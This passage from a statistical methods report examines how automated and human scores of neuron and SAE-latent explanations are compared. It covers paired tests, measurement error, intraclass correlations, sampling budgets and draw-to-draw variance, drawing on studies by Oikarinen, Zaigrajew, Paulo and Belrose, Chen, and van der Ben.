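A paired comparison requires both scores to come from the same unit. Neuron 17 of ResNet-50 and neuron 17 of a ViT share only a number, so the scores of neurons paired by number would have a correlation near zero. The same applies to two SAEs, even if both were trained on activations from the same layer. Their latents come in arbitrary order, the SAEs may differ in size, and one latent in the smaller SAE may correspond to several in the larger one. Researchers could match latents that activate on similar texts, but the comparison would then exclude latents without a match, which may be where the two SAEs differ most.

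Comparisons between models or SAEs can't pair units, so they need the unpaired formula and larger samples. LINE's average AUC was 0.97 on 100 ResNet-50 neurons and 0.94 on 100 ViT-B/16 neurons, with a standard deviation of 0.07 in each sample. The gap of 0.03 is about three times its standard error of 0.010. This supports a difference between the two layers sampled under LINE, but a claim comparing convolutional networks with transformers, or one SAE design with another, would need several trained models of each kind.

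Researchers can pair the two methods' scores within each model and then compare the gaps across models. If method A beats B by 0.10 in one model and 0.02 in another, the variance of the difference between these gaps is the sum of their two paired variances.

### The rankings of Oikarinen and colleagues

Before paying raters for their study of vision neurons, Oikarinen and colleagues compared methods automatically. They used SigLIP, a model that estimates how well an image matches a text, to predict each neuron's activations from its explanation, then scored the explanation by the correlation between predicted and real activations. Three of the methods have not appeared earlier in this report. Network Dissection compares a neuron's activation maps with images in which people have outlined the concepts. Describe-and-Dissect (DnD) captions the images that activate a neuron most and has a language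 model summarize the captions. Linear Explanations describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat, but in this table it could use only one concept. It learns its concepts either from dataset labels or from SigLIP's estimates. The ± values are standard errors.

| Method | Neurons scored | ResNet-50 | ViT-B-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations (SigLIP) | All | 0.241 ± 0.002 | 0.297 ± 0.004 |
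| CLIP-Dissect | All | 0.190 ± 0.002 | 0.185 ± 0.004 |
| INVERT | All | 0.187 ± 0.002 | 0.134 ± 0.004 |
| Linear Explanations (labels) | All | 0.179 ± 0.002 | 0.270 ± 0.004 |
| DnD | All | 0.153 ± 0.002 | 0.105 ± 0.003 |
| MAIA | 100 per model | 0.140 ± 0.009 | 0.150 ± 0.021 |
| Network Dissection | All | 0.124 ± 0.002 | 0.034 ± 0.002 |
| MILAN | All | 0.092 ± 0.002 | 0.019 ± 0.002 |

"All" means 2,048 neurons in ResNet-50's layer and 3,072 in ViT-B-16's. With so many neurons, even small gaps between most methods are well outside sampling error. MAIA is the exception because its average comes from only 100 neurons. On ViT-B-16, that average is 0.035 below CLIP-Dissect's, but the standard error of the gap is 0.021, nearly all of it from MAIA's small sample. MAIA could be as good as CLIP-Dissect on this model, or worse than INVERT.

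Restricting CLIP-Dissect to MAIA's 100 neurons would discard 97% of its scores and could still make the comparison more precise. If the random 100 happened to be easy to explain, MAIA's average is too high relative to methods scored on the whole layer. CLIP-Dissect would probably also do well on those neurons, so the luck of the draw would largely cancel. When both methods have the same standard deviation, restricting to the shared neurons reduces the error if

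$$
\frac{2(1-\rho)\,\sigma^2}{n}<\frac{\sigma^2}{n},\qquad\text{that is, if }\rho>0.5
$$

If the correlation were 0.8, the standard error of the ViT-B-16 gap would fall from 0.021 to about 0.013. This would require no new explanations or ratings, because the scores already exist.

Comparing methods on the same neurons would solve a more serious problem for Clustered Compositional Explanations, whose 984 and 422 neurons may not be random samples of their layers. A comparison on the same 422 neurons would be fair, though the result would hold only for neurons like those. Even the two versions of this method used different samples, since the shorter version covered all of ResNet-50's layer but only 1,420 neurons of ViT-B-16.

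The SigLIP version of Linear Explanations chose its concepts with the same SigLIP model that later scored them, a possible source of bias that the small standard errors don't rule out. This version came first on ResNet-50, but the version that learned from labels came fourth, behind CLIP-Dissect and INVERT. The first place may therefore partly reflect the use of SigLIP for both steps.

Human ratings offer a more independent comparison. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports the final version of the crowd-sourced study. Like the 2025 version, it covers five methods and 100 random neurons per model, but it uses three workers per image and 180 images per explanation. The table shows the average correlation and its standard error for two ways of combining the workers' answers. The first starts by assuming that a concept is equally likely to appear in every image.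 The second starts from SigLIP's estimate and updates it with the workers' answers.

| Method | ResNet-50, equal prior | ResNet-50, SigLIP prior | ViT-B-16, equal prior | ViT-B-16, SigLIP prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations (SigLIP) | 0.126 ± 0.011 | 0.180 ± 0.008 | 0.102 ± 0.012 | 0.245 ± 0.021 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.102 ± 0.009 | 0.136 ± 0.008 | 0.093 ± 0.014 | 0.157 ± 0.017 |
| INVERT | 0.098 ± 0.010 | 0.147 ± 0.005 | 0.064 ± 0.014 | 0.117 ± 0.020 |
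| DnD | 0.101 ± 0.008 | 0.118 ± 0.007 | 0.069 ± 0.013 | 0.090 ± 0.015 |
| MAIA | 0.088 ± 0.010 | 0.099 ± 0.008 | 0.056 ± 0.012 | 0.126 ± 0.017 |

Linear Explanations scores highest in every column, but on ViT-B-16 its lead over CLIP-Dissect is 0.088 with the SigLIP prior and only 0.008 without it. The prior may make the scores more accurate, since it reduced the typical error of the correlation from about 25% to 20% in a test on neurons with known concepts. But the explanations in that test came from dataset labels, so the test couldn't detect a bias towards explanations selected using SigLIP. Replacing SigLIP with its successor, SigLIP 2, produced similar results, though the two models may share the same biases.

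The five methods explained the same neurons, but the published *p*-values come from a two-sample *t* test, which treats the samples as independent. With the equal prior, Linear Explanations and CLIP-Dissect did not differ significantly on either model (*p* = 0.06 on ResNet-50 and 0.43 on ViT-B-16). In a paired test, the ResNet-50 gap of 0.024 would be significant at the 5% level if the two methods' scores had a correlation of about 0.3 or more. The ViT-B-16 gap would be significant only if the correlation were above 0.95.

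The study makes 16 comparisons between Linear Explanations and the other methods, and 14 are significant at the 5% level. The Holm correction would leave 12, removing the two comparisons with DnD under the equal prior, though a paired test might well restore them. The *p*-values are somewhat uncertain because they don't all match the published averages. For INVERT on ResNet-50 with the SigLIP prior, the averages and standard errors imply a *p*-value below 0.001, but the published value is 0.0098.

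The ranking below first place is much less settled. MAIA is third on ViT-B-16 with the SigLIP prior and last without it. On ResNet-50 with the SigLIP prior, CLIP-Dissect was second in the 2025 version, but INVERT is second in the final version. Oikarinen and colleagues conclude that MAIA and DnD, which both rely on language models, did not outperform simpler methods. They attribute this to the two methods' focus on the strongest activations and their less consistent descriptions. Neither method ever comes first, which supports a modest reading of the conclusion, but the data do not support a claim that both are worse than INVERT.

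The researchers also tried the explanations on a practical task. For each class in a new dataset, they picked the ResNet-50 neuron whose explanation was closest to the class name and measured how well it detected the class. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Linear Explanations reached an average AUC of 0.787 and CLIP-Dissect 0.763. On photographs of places, the two methods were nearly tied, at 0.727 and 0.726.

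### Do LINE's gains hold up?

Zaigrajew and colleagues compared LINE with CLIP-Dissect, INVERT and DnD using the signed-rank test, with scores paired by neuron. They tested AUC and MAD in six combinations of model and dataset, and 35 of the 36 *p*-values were significant. The exception was the MAD comparison with CLIP-Dissect on a ResNet18 trained on Places365, a dataset of scenes (*p* = 0.15). They mention no correction for multiple tests, but all 35 remain significant under the Holm correction. Under Bonferroni, three would lose significance, all of them comparisons with CLIP-Dissect on Places365.

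The paper gives no confidence intervals for the average gains, and the signed-rank test doesn't supply them. Readers can calculate unpaired intervals. On that ResNet18, LINE's AUC was 0.93 ± 0.10 and CLIP-Dissect's was 0.89 ± 0.15, so the gap of 0.04 has an unpaired interval from about 0.005 to 0.075. The paired interval is probably narrower, but only the researchers can calculate it.

The paper also helps explain why CLIP-Dissect scored lower on ResNet-50 here than in CoSy's own benchmark. CoSy's researchers added the dataset's class names to CLIP-Dissect's word list, but Zaigrajew and colleagues left them out. LINE, however, starts its search with ImageNet's class names, so comparing it with CLIP-Dissect partly compares their word lists.

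INVERT is a fairer comparison in this respect because it uses the same class names as LINE. A reduced version of LINE, which picks the best of its ten starting labels without using the language model to generate new ones, averaged an AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.82 for INVERT. This version chooses the label whose generated images activate the neuron most. CoSy also scores labels by how strongly generated images activate the neuron, and it uses the same image generator. Much of LINE's advantage could come from optimizing something very close to the measure CoSy uses.

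Zaigrajew and colleagues checked part of this by running LINE with a different generator. Its average AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.93, still well above the best competitor's 0.84. The shared generator therefore accounts for little of the lead, although the new version still selects labels by the same principle.

They also scored all methods by correlation with SigLIP's predictions, which involves no generated images. Unlike AUC and MAD, Pearson correlation passed both sanity checks of Oikarinen and colleagues. On this score the full LINE averaged 0.047, its reduced version 0.045, and DnD 0.041. The paper reports no significance test for the difference between LINE and DnD. A bug in DnD's code affected its results on the two vision transformers. On the four ResNets alone, DnD averaged 0.058 and LINE 0.056. LINE's lead on AUC is real for these neurons, but there is little evidence that it describes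 them better across their whole range of activation.

### Baselines that ignore the explanation

A comparison can also include a method that doesn't use the explanation. If it scores as well on the same units as a scorer that does, a high score is weak evidence that the explanation is good. Chen tested several such methods on public data.

OpenAI's 2023 release, which includes simulation scores, lists the five texts with the highest activations first for each neuron, followed by others. Chen tested a rule that predicts activity on every token of the first five texts and none elsewhere. Over 400 neurons, the rule's predictions had an average correlation of 0.227 with the actual activations, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulator, which did read the explanations. The rule beat the simulator on 287 neurons. Chen devised the rule after examining the data, so its advantage may be somewhat overstated.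 GPT-4 also couldn't have exploited the order of the texts, because it never saw it. The result shows that a simulation score on such data can be fairly high without any knowledge of what a neuron responds to.

The other rule, for fuzzing, answers yes whenever the middle token is marked. On Neuronpedia's stored tests for 500 random GPT-2 latents, it reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that produced the stored scores. In these tests, the scorer sees 17-token snippets, and the strongest activation is on the middle token in 91% of the activating snippets.

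Neuronpedia doesn't store which tokens were marked, so Chen had to rebuild the marks from the pipeline's code and infer which version had run. The positions of the marks in the non-activating snippets are uncertain. If they were random, the rule would average 0.880 and beat the stored scorers on only 523 of 1,001 runs, which is compatible with a tie. A second rule reached 0.969 by counting the marks, regardless of position. Counting works because the pipeline put more marks in non-activating snippets than in activating ones.

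These results don't prove that language models exploit these cues. When the middle-token rule gave the wrong answer, the scorers usually didn't follow it, but there were only 16 such snippets per scorer. The scorers' accuracy rose with the counting rule's, so Chen leaves open whether they use the number of marks. A preregistered test also failed to show that the position cue changes which latents score highest.

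Shuffling the explanations tests whether a particular scorer uses them, which these rules can't test. A scorer that relied on the marks alone would do just as well with the wrong explanation, but Jev did much worse. On 49 latents, using snippets cut so that the peak could fall anywhere, Jev's average correlation was 0.331 when given the real explanations and 0.013 when given shuffled ones. For the open model Llama-3.1-8B, the averages were 0.194 and 0.019. Two smaller open models scored about as badly with the right explanations as with the wrong ones, so their scores contain no detectable information about explanation quality.

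However, a shuffled baseline can make a scorer look better than it is. Chen trained a small model to predict which tokens in Neuronpedia's snippets activate a latent. On latents it hadn't seen in training, it scored 0.526 with the right explanations and about a third of that with shuffled ones. The same model trained without any explanations scored 0.438, which is 83% of the first model's score, using the snippets alone. The shuffled comparison exaggerated how much the first model relied on explanations, because the wrong ones misled it.

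Testing more units doesn't remove this kind of bias. With 500 latents and a standard deviation of 0.1, the 95% interval around an average score of 0.838 extends less than 0.01 on either side, but a rule that ignores the explanation can still score higher. The bias also doesn't necessarily cancel when two methods are tested on the same snippets. If a scorer answered half of the items from the marks alone, a true gap of 0.06 between the methods would appear as 0.03, and a larger sample would only bring the estimate closer to 0.03.

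## Measurement error in the score of a single unit

A scorer tests an explanation on a limited number of inputs, so the same explanation would usually get a somewhat different score on other inputs. This error has little effect on an average over many units, but it makes it much harder to tell which units have the best explanations.

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, tested SAE latents with a puzzle that makes the measurement error in a latent's score easy to calculate. Each puzzle shows five snippets of text, four of which activate the latent, and the solver has to find the one that doesn't. A latent's score is the share of its puzzles that the solver gets right, and guessing gives 20% on average. On 105 latents, people averaged 64%. They saw only about 10 to 20 puzzles per latent, and 8 for some.

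If the solver would get a share *p* right in the long run, the score from *m* independent puzzles has an error with standard deviation

$$
\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m}}
$$

For a latent with a long-run score of 64%, the standard error of the measured score is 17 percentage points with 8 puzzles and 7 points with 50, the number that Paulo and Belrose gave to the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With 8 puzzles, this latent has a 15% chance of scoring above 80%, which Paulo and Belrose count as a very high degree of interpretability. With 50 puzzles, the chance is under 1%. About a third of the latents scored above 80% with human solvers, some of them probably by luck.

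### Long-run score plus error

The score *yᵢ* of unit *i* is the sum of two parts:

$$
y_i=\tau_i+e_i
$$

Here *τᵢ* is the long-run score, the average over infinitely many repetitions with the same explanation and scorer but fresh test inputs. The error *eᵢ* is the actual score minus *τᵢ*, so it averages zero over those repetitions. If the scorer makes the same mistake in interpreting an explanation every time, that mistake is included in *τᵢ*, and repetition will not reveal it.

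Inconsistency in the scorer can also add error, but for some scorers this error is tiny. When Chen sent the same inputs to Jev twice, fewer than 10% of the single-token predictions were identical, but the two sets of predictions had a correlation of at least 0.995. Reducing the error therefore requires new snippets, since running Jev again on the same ones would barely help.

If each test input contributes an independent error with variance σ²ₑ, and the long-run scores have variance σ²ᵤ across units, the variance of the observed scores is

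$$
\sigma^2_{\text{obs}}=\sigma_u^2+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{m}
$$

Suppose the long-run scores of a layer's units have a standard deviation of 0.12 and the error in each unit's score has a standard deviation of 0.09. The variances add up to 0.0144 + 0.0081 = 0.0225, so the observed scores have a standard deviation of 0.15. With 100 units, the standard error of the average is 0.015. This standard error already includes the measurement error, because researchers calculate it from the observed scores, so adding a term for noise would count the error twice. With perfect measurement, the standard error would still be 0.012.

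This works only if the errors of different units are independent. If the scorer tests every unit on the same few texts, and those texts happen to be easy, many scores will be too high together. The spread between units doesn't show this shared error.

The finite-population correction applies only to the uncertainty about which units were sampled, because measurement error remains even when a whole layer is scored. In a layer of 2,048 neurons, independent errors of 0.09 per neuron still give the average a standard error of 0.002, which is small enough to ignore in most studies.

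Noise distorts the share of units above a threshold, even in a very large sample. If the scores in the example follow a bell curve around 0.60, about 5% of the long-run scores exceed 0.80, but about 9% of the observed scores do. Scoring more units would only give a more precise estimate of the inflated 9%.

An error of 0.09 is realistic for small tests. The older fuzzing runs on Neuronpedia that Chen examined use 20 activating snippets and 5 others per latent. If a scorer is right on 90% of activating snippets and 80% of the others in the long run, the error in balanced accuracy has a standard deviation of

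$$
\frac12\sqrt{\frac{0.9\times0.1}{20}+\frac{0.8\times0.2}{5}}\approx 0.096
$$

Nearly nine tenths of the error variance comes from the five non-activating snippets. A test with 12 activating and 13 non-activating snippets would take the same effort and reduce the error to 0.07.

### The intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from stable differences between units:

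$$
\text{ICC}=\frac{\sigma_u^2}{\sigma_u^2+\sigma_e^2/m}
$$

It is 1 if every unit would get the same score again and 0 if the differences between units are pure noise. Researchers can estimate it by scoring the same units twice on separate sets of inputs, as in this invented example:

| Unit | First score | Second score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| B | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
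| C | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| D | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| E | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| All units | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.60 |

Each unit's two scores differ by 0.20. The error variance of a single score is half the average squared difference, or 0.02. The variance of the five unit averages is 0.0425, but this includes half the error variance of a single score, so the estimated variance of the long-run scores is 0.0425 − 0.01 = 0.0325. The ICC of a single score is 0.0325 / (0.0325 + 0.02), or 0.62. Averaging the two scores raises it to 0.0325 / 0.0425, or 0.76. A real estimate would need many more than five units.

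The overall average moved by only 0.04 between the two measurements, because some units' scores rose and others fell. The ranking changed much more, with unit B moving from third to first and D overtaking both C and E.

An ICC depends on what changed between the measurements, and van der Ben and colleagues measured it for changes of corpus, draw and explainer. It also depends on how much the units differ, so the same test will have a high ICC on a layer that mixes excellent and useless explanations and a low one on a layer where all explanations are about equally good. A high ICC does not show that a test measures the right thing, because a rule that ignores the explanation can also give each unit nearly the same score every time.

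Noise also limits how strongly two sets of scores can correlate. Even if two scorers would agree perfectly with unlimited puzzles, the expected correlation between their observed scores is the square root of the product of their ICCs. In Paulo and Belrose's study, the rank correlation between the human scores and Claude's was 0.83. If the human scores had a standard deviation of 0.25 and came from 15 puzzles per latent, their ICC would be about 0.81. With 50 puzzles per latent, Claude's would be about 0.93, so the correlation could hardly exceed 0.87. Claude and the human solvers may agree about the latents much better than 0.83 suggests.

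### Why the ten best units get worse

Papers often present the units with the highest scores as examples. A unit can reach the top of the list because its explanation is good, because its error was positive, or both, so the top units have unusually lucky errors on average. New test inputs bring new errors, and the scores tend to fall. If long-run scores and errors both follow bell curves, the expected second score of a unit that first scored *y* is

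$$
\mu+\text{ICC}\times(y-\mu)
$$

where μ is the average over all units. In the layer with an average of 0.60 and standard deviations of 0.12 and 0.09, the ICC is 0.0144 / 0.0225, or 0.64. A unit that scored 0.90 can expect 0.79 the next time.

If researchers score 100 units from this layer, the ten best will average about 0.86. If they score all 100 again on new inputs, those ten will average about 0.77, although the units and their explanations are the same. Only about four of them will be among the ten best the second time. The average over all 100 units will typically change by about 0.01.

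A score of 0.15 in the worst-ranked unit is equally suspect, and such units tend to score higher when retested. In both cases, selecting units on one set of inputs and reporting their scores on another removes the selection bias. Retesting ten units takes little effort.

### Choosing between explanations of one unit

The same problem arises when researchers generate several explanations for a unit and keep the highest-scoring one. Chen took 49 GPT-2 latents with a total of 105 explanations on Neuronpedia, two for most latents, and had Jev score every explanation on two sets of text. One set contained Neuronpedia's stored snippets, and the other contained longer windows that Chen cut from web text, about ten per latent.

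Chen then divided each set's texts at random into two halves, 2,000 times, and checked whether the same explanation scored best on both halves. The best explanation differed in 25% of cases in one set and 31% in the other. If explanations were chosen at random, it would differ in about 52% of cases, so the scores contain some information about which explanation is better, but not much. Between half of one set and half of the other, the best explanation differed in 29% of cases, about as often as between two halves of the same set. Chen concludes that the data can't show whether the kind of text changes which explanation is best.

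The tests ranked latents far more reliably than they ranked explanations of the same latent. Chen used split halves to estimate the highest correlation between the two sets' rankings that each set's own noise would allow, and these ceilings were 0.925 and 0.888. Latents were probably easier to rank because they differ a lot in how well their explanations work. Two explanations of the same latent are often nearly equally good, so an error too small to matter between latents can easily reverse the order of the explanations.

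The halves in this check are smaller than the full sets, so choices based on all the text should be more stable than the 25% and 31% suggest. But a pipeline that keeps the best of several explanations after ten test windows will often keep the wrong one. The winning score will also be too high on average, for the same reason that the scores of the ten best units are too high.

### More units or more examples per unit

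Researchers with a fixed budget can score many units roughly or a few units precisely. Let *cᵤ* be the fixed cost of adding a unit, mainly for writing its explanation, and *cₑ* the cost of one test example. A budget *C* then pays for

$$
n=\frac{C}{c_u+c_e\,m}
$$

units with *m* examples each. Putting this into the variance of the average gives

$$
\text{Var}(\bar y)=\frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_u^2+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{m}\right)
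=\frac{1}{C}\left(\sigma_u^2c_u+\sigma_e^2c_e+\sigma_u^2c_e\,m+\frac{\sigma_e^2c_u}{m}\right)
$$

Only the last two terms depend on *m*. One grows with the number of examples and the other shrinks, and their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

$$
m^*=\sqrt{\frac{c_u}{c_e}\times\frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sigma_u^2}}
$$

Suppose an explanation costs 0.8 cents and a test snippet 0.05 cents, close to the prices of automated detection given earlier. The cost ratio is 16. Let the long-run scores have a standard deviation of 0.12, as before, and let the error be 0.09 with 25 snippets, so the error variance per snippet is 25 × 0.0081 = 0.2025. The variance ratio is then 0.2025 / 0.0144, or about 14, and the best number of snippets is the square root of 16 × 14.06, which is 15. With a budget of 10 dollars, the options look like this:

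| Snippets per unit | Units scored | Standard error of the average | ICC of a unit's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 952 | 0.0076 | 0.26 |
| 15 | 645 | 0.0066 | 0.52 |
| 25 | 487 | 0.0068 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 172 | 0.0098 | 0.88 |
| 200 | 92 | 0.0129 | 0.93 |

The plan that best estimates the average would rank units poorly, because nearly half the variance in their scores would be noise. The standard error of the average changes so little between 15 and 25 snippets that it makes sense to choose 25 or a few more if anyone might use the individual scores. A study mainly meant to find the best units needs 100 or more snippets, at least for the candidates near the top.

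The best number of test examples grows only as the square root of the explanation's cost. The agent MAIA cost about 65 cents per ResNet-50 neuron, about 80 times as much as the explanation in this calculation. With the other numbers unchanged, the best number would be about 135, nine times as many.

The formula is only approximate for correlation scores, such as simulation scores, because a correlation is not an average of separate scores for each example. Its error depends on the correlation itself. For *m* independent pairs of bell-shaped values with a true correlation ρ, the error has a standard deviation of about

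$$
\frac{1-\rho^2}{\sqrt m}
$$

With the same number of pairs, the error is nearly five times as large for ρ = 0.3 as for ρ = 0.9. Real activations are also far from bell-shaped. Most are zero, so a few strongly active tokens can determine the correlation. Tokens from the same snippet are not independent. A small test may contain so few active tokens that the correlation is biased as well as noisy, and scoring more units doesn't remove this bias. Before choosing *m*, researchers can score a few dozen units on two separate sets of examples and estimate the error from the differences, as in the five-unit table.

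### When the scorers are people

Human raters also make errors. For the final version of their crowd-sourced study, Oikarinen and colleagues collected ratings for ten ResNet-50 neurons with known concepts, using 600 images per neuron and nine online workers per image. The workers were wrong about 23% of the time, compared with 13% in the earlier test on five neurons.

Rating errors are especially harmful when a concept is rare. Suppose a neuron is equally active on all 50 images that show a certain concept and inactive on the other 49,950. With correct labels, the correlation between its activity and the labels is 1. If one worker labels each image and is wrong 23% of the time, whether or not the concept is present, the workers will mark fewer than 40 of the 50 relevant images and about 11,500 of the others, and the correlation falls to 0.04. Taking the majority of three workers raises it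 only to 0.07. Real workers probably make fewer mistakes on images that clearly don't fit, but their mistakes still lower the correlation. Because random rating mistakes lower every neuron's long-run score, averaging over neurons doesn't cancel them.

Rare concepts are also the reason why Oikarinen and colleagues showed workers mainly informative images, a technique called importance sampling. In this example, a random sample of 180 images has an 84% chance of containing none of the 50 relevant ones. The correlation is the average over all images of the product of two standardized values, the neuron's activation and the concept label. The ideal method would select each image with a probability proportional to the size of this product. The labels are unknown before the study, so SigLIP estimates them:

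$$
q(x)=0.8\,q_{\text{SigLIP}}(x)+0.2\,p(x)
$$

Here *p* is the probability under uniform sampling. Each sampled image gets the weight *p*/*q*, so an image with ten times the usual chance of selection counts a tenth as much. The uniform part gives images that SigLIP overlooked a chance of selection and limits every weight to at most 5. According to Oikarinen and colleagues, this method needs about 13 times fewer images for the same accuracy.

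Precision still varies between neurons. In a simulation with 180 images and no rater errors, the typical error was 9% of the true correlation for concepts that SigLIP recognized almost perfectly and 27% for concepts it recognized at close to chance level. For the poorly recognized concepts, importance sampling was hardly better than uniform sampling.

To handle the workers' mistakes, the researchers replaced the majority vote with Bayes' rule. If *R* stands for the ratings of an image and *C* for the presence of the concept, the label becomes

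$$
P(C\mid R)=\frac{P(R\mid C)\,P(C)}{P(R\mid C)\,P(C)+P(R\mid \text{not }C)\,P(\text{not }C)}
$$

If two of three workers say that the concept is present in an image, a majority vote would give the image a label of 1. With an error rate of 23% and an equal prior of 5% for every image, Bayes' rule gives a label of 0.15, because the concept is so rare that the two workers are more likely to be wrong than right. If all three say yes, the label is 0.66. The prior can matter more than the votes, since two yes votes out of three would give 0.97 if SigLIP had put the prior for this image at 90%.

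Oikarinen and colleagues estimate that this step reduces the number of ratings needed by a factor of about 3, though they estimated about 5 in the 2025 version of the paper. Together with importance sampling, it reduces the cost of a study of 1,000 explanations by a factor of about 40, from about $90,000 to $2,160. Scoring with SigLIP alone had only about 15% more error than the human study, but this test used dataset labels, which SigLIP may recognize more easily than the vaguer descriptions that some methods produce.

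Even with SigLIP's prior, the remaining error of about 20% is large for a single neuron. For Linear Explanations on ResNet-50, where the average score was 0.180, this is an error of about 0.036. The scores of the 100 neurons had a standard deviation of about 0.08, so roughly a fifth of their variance would be measurement error. Removing all of this error would lower the standard error of the average only from 0.008 to about 0.007. Switching to the equal prior, by contrast, lowered the average itself by 0.054.

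## Evaluation choices that shift the scores of all units together

All five methods that Oikarinen and colleagues tested scored lower on both models with the equal prior than with the SigLIP prior. For Linear Explanations on ResNet-50, the drop was about five times the standard error, although the neurons, explanations and ratings were the same. Readers can't detect such a change from the standard error, because researchers calculate it from the differences between neurons' scores, and those differences stay the same when a choice moves every score by the same amount.

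The corpus, the scorer, the prompt and even the random seed can also shift the scores of all units together. The uncertainty they add to an average depends on how many versions of each the researchers try.

### The variance of an average over units and draws

Suppose researchers score *n* units on each of *K* draws, where every draw is a new random selection of example inputs. The score of unit *i* in draw *k* is then

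$$
y_{ik}=\mu+u_i+d_k+(ud)_{ik}
$$

Here μ is the long-run average over all units and draws, and *uᵢ* is how far unit *i* typically lies from it. The shift *dₖ* is common to all units in draw *k*. The last term, the interaction, is what remains for unit *i* in draw *k*.

The average over all *nK* scores contains *n* different unit effects, *K* different draw shifts and *nK* different interactions. If they are all independent, its variance is

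$$
\text{Var}(\bar y)=\frac{\sigma_u^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_d^2}{K}+\frac{\sigma_{ud}^2}{nK}
$$

The middle term doesn't contain *n*, so it stays the same however many units the researchers score. Take unit effects with a standard deviation of 0.20 and interactions with one of 0.15. Together they give the 0.25 of the table entry in the first section. Add a modest shared shift with a standard deviation of 0.05:

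| Units | Draws | Standard error from differences between units | Actual standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 0.035 | 0.061 |
| 500 | 1 | 0.011 | 0.051 |
| 5,000 | 1 | 0.004 | 0.050 |
| 50 | 5 | 0.030 | 0.037 |
| 500 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.024 |

With one draw, increasing the sample from 50 units to 5,000 makes the usual standard error ten times smaller but barely changes the actual standard error. Scoring 50 units in each of five draws takes only 250 scores and gives a more accurate average than scoring 5,000 units in one draw.

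A draw shifts all scores together only if the units share something in it, such as the same test texts or random seed. If the program selects inputs independently for each unit, the variation between draws is part of the interaction term, which does shrink as *n* grows.

The corpus, scorer and prompt each add a similar term, divided by the number of versions tried, which is usually one. Researchers choose these versions deliberately, so the formula is only a rough guide. A shift that affects two methods equally cancels out when one study scores both the same way, but not when readers compare averages from different papers.

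### How pipeline choices affect the scores of SAE latents

Van der Ben and colleagues measured how much such choices matter by changing one part of the pipeline at a time. Their main SAEs were BatchTopK SAEs with 16,384 latents for Pythia-160M and 65,536 for Apertus-8B. In most experiments, the explainer was Google's Gemini Flash, and it saw the ten texts that activated a latent most strongly. Gemini Flash was also the scorer throughout. The researchers varied:

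- the corpus (the Pile, C4, Wikipedia or code), with a new explanation for each;
- the draw, with five random selections of 10 texts from a latent's 100 most strongly activating ones, and a new explanation for each;
- the explainer (Gemini Flash or OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini);
- the wording, with three paraphrases of each original explanation;
- the SAE type (BatchTopK, Matryoshka or standard).

They computed simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity scores. For purity, the scorer rates how clearly each text expresses the explained concept. Purity is 1 if every text that clearly expresses the concept activates the latent more strongly than every text that doesn't.

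The table shows the ICC, the share of score variance due to stable differences between latents. The first number in each cell is for Pythia-160M and the second for Apertus-8B. Van der Ben and colleagues call values of at least 0.75 good and values below 0.50 poor.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
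| Draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Paraphrasing an explanation hardly changes its simulation or detection score. Gemini Flash both wrote and scored the paraphrases, which might have made the scores look more stable than they are, but paraphrases by GPT-4o-mini gave similar ICCs on Pythia-160M (0.80 for simulation and 0.87 for detection). Changing the explainer affects the scores more, and changing the corpus or the draw leaves little agreement on any score.

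A low ICC across corpora may reflect real changes in what a latent responds to, rather than a fault in the test. For example, a latent that responds to legal language in prose may do something else in code, so its score should change. Van der Ben and colleagues point out that reliability is also poor between the Pile and C4, where this explanation is less convincing because both are general web text.

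Conversely, a latent's score can stay stable while its explanation changes across datasets. The explanations of latent 63699 in Apertus-8B described headings and titles on the Pile, physical properties on C4, attributed statements on Wikipedia and assembly language on code. These descriptions have little in common, but all four had simulation scores between 0.68 and 0.82.

Fuzzing has a poor ICC in every row, and van der Ben and colleagues advise against relying on it alone. However, their average fuzzing scores were only 0.51 to 0.57, where guessing gives 0.5. When scores are this close to chance, there are few stable differences between latents for an ICC to detect. The Neuronpedia fuzzing scores that Chen examined averaged over 0.8, so the low ICCs may reflect van der Ben and colleagues' version of fuzzing more than fuzzing in general.

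### Average scores in five draws

Van der Ben and colleagues write that "Mean scores are stable across most conditions" and that this hides instability in single latents. Their own table of averages supports this for detection but contradicts it for simulation and purity. These are the averages in each draw, over about 239 latents for Pythia-160M and 159 for Apertus-8B:

| Draw | Simulation, Pythia | Simulation, Apertus | Purity, Pythia | Purity, Apertus | Detection, Pythia | Detection, Apertus |
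|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.206 | 0.151 | 0.554 | 0.559 | 0.611 | 0.604 |
| 1 | 0.273 | 0.205 | 0.623 | 0.610 | 0.617 | 0.599 |
| 2 | 0.522 | 0.459 | 0.485 | 0.460 | 0.629 | 0.600 |
| 3 | 0.081 | 0.085 | 0.394 | 0.398 | 0.618 | 0.603 |
| 4 | −0.124 | −0.128 | 0.302 | 0.283 | 0.616 | 0.601 |
| Standard deviation | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.007 | 0.002 |

From draw 2, a reader would conclude that explanations of Pythia-160M's latents predict activations fairly well. In draw 4, they predict activations slightly worse than uninformative guesses would. The usual standard error of each simulation average is about 0.02, less than a tenth of the standard deviation between draws. Two teams that scored the same latents, each with one draw, would typically get averages 0.34 apart if their draws varied this much.

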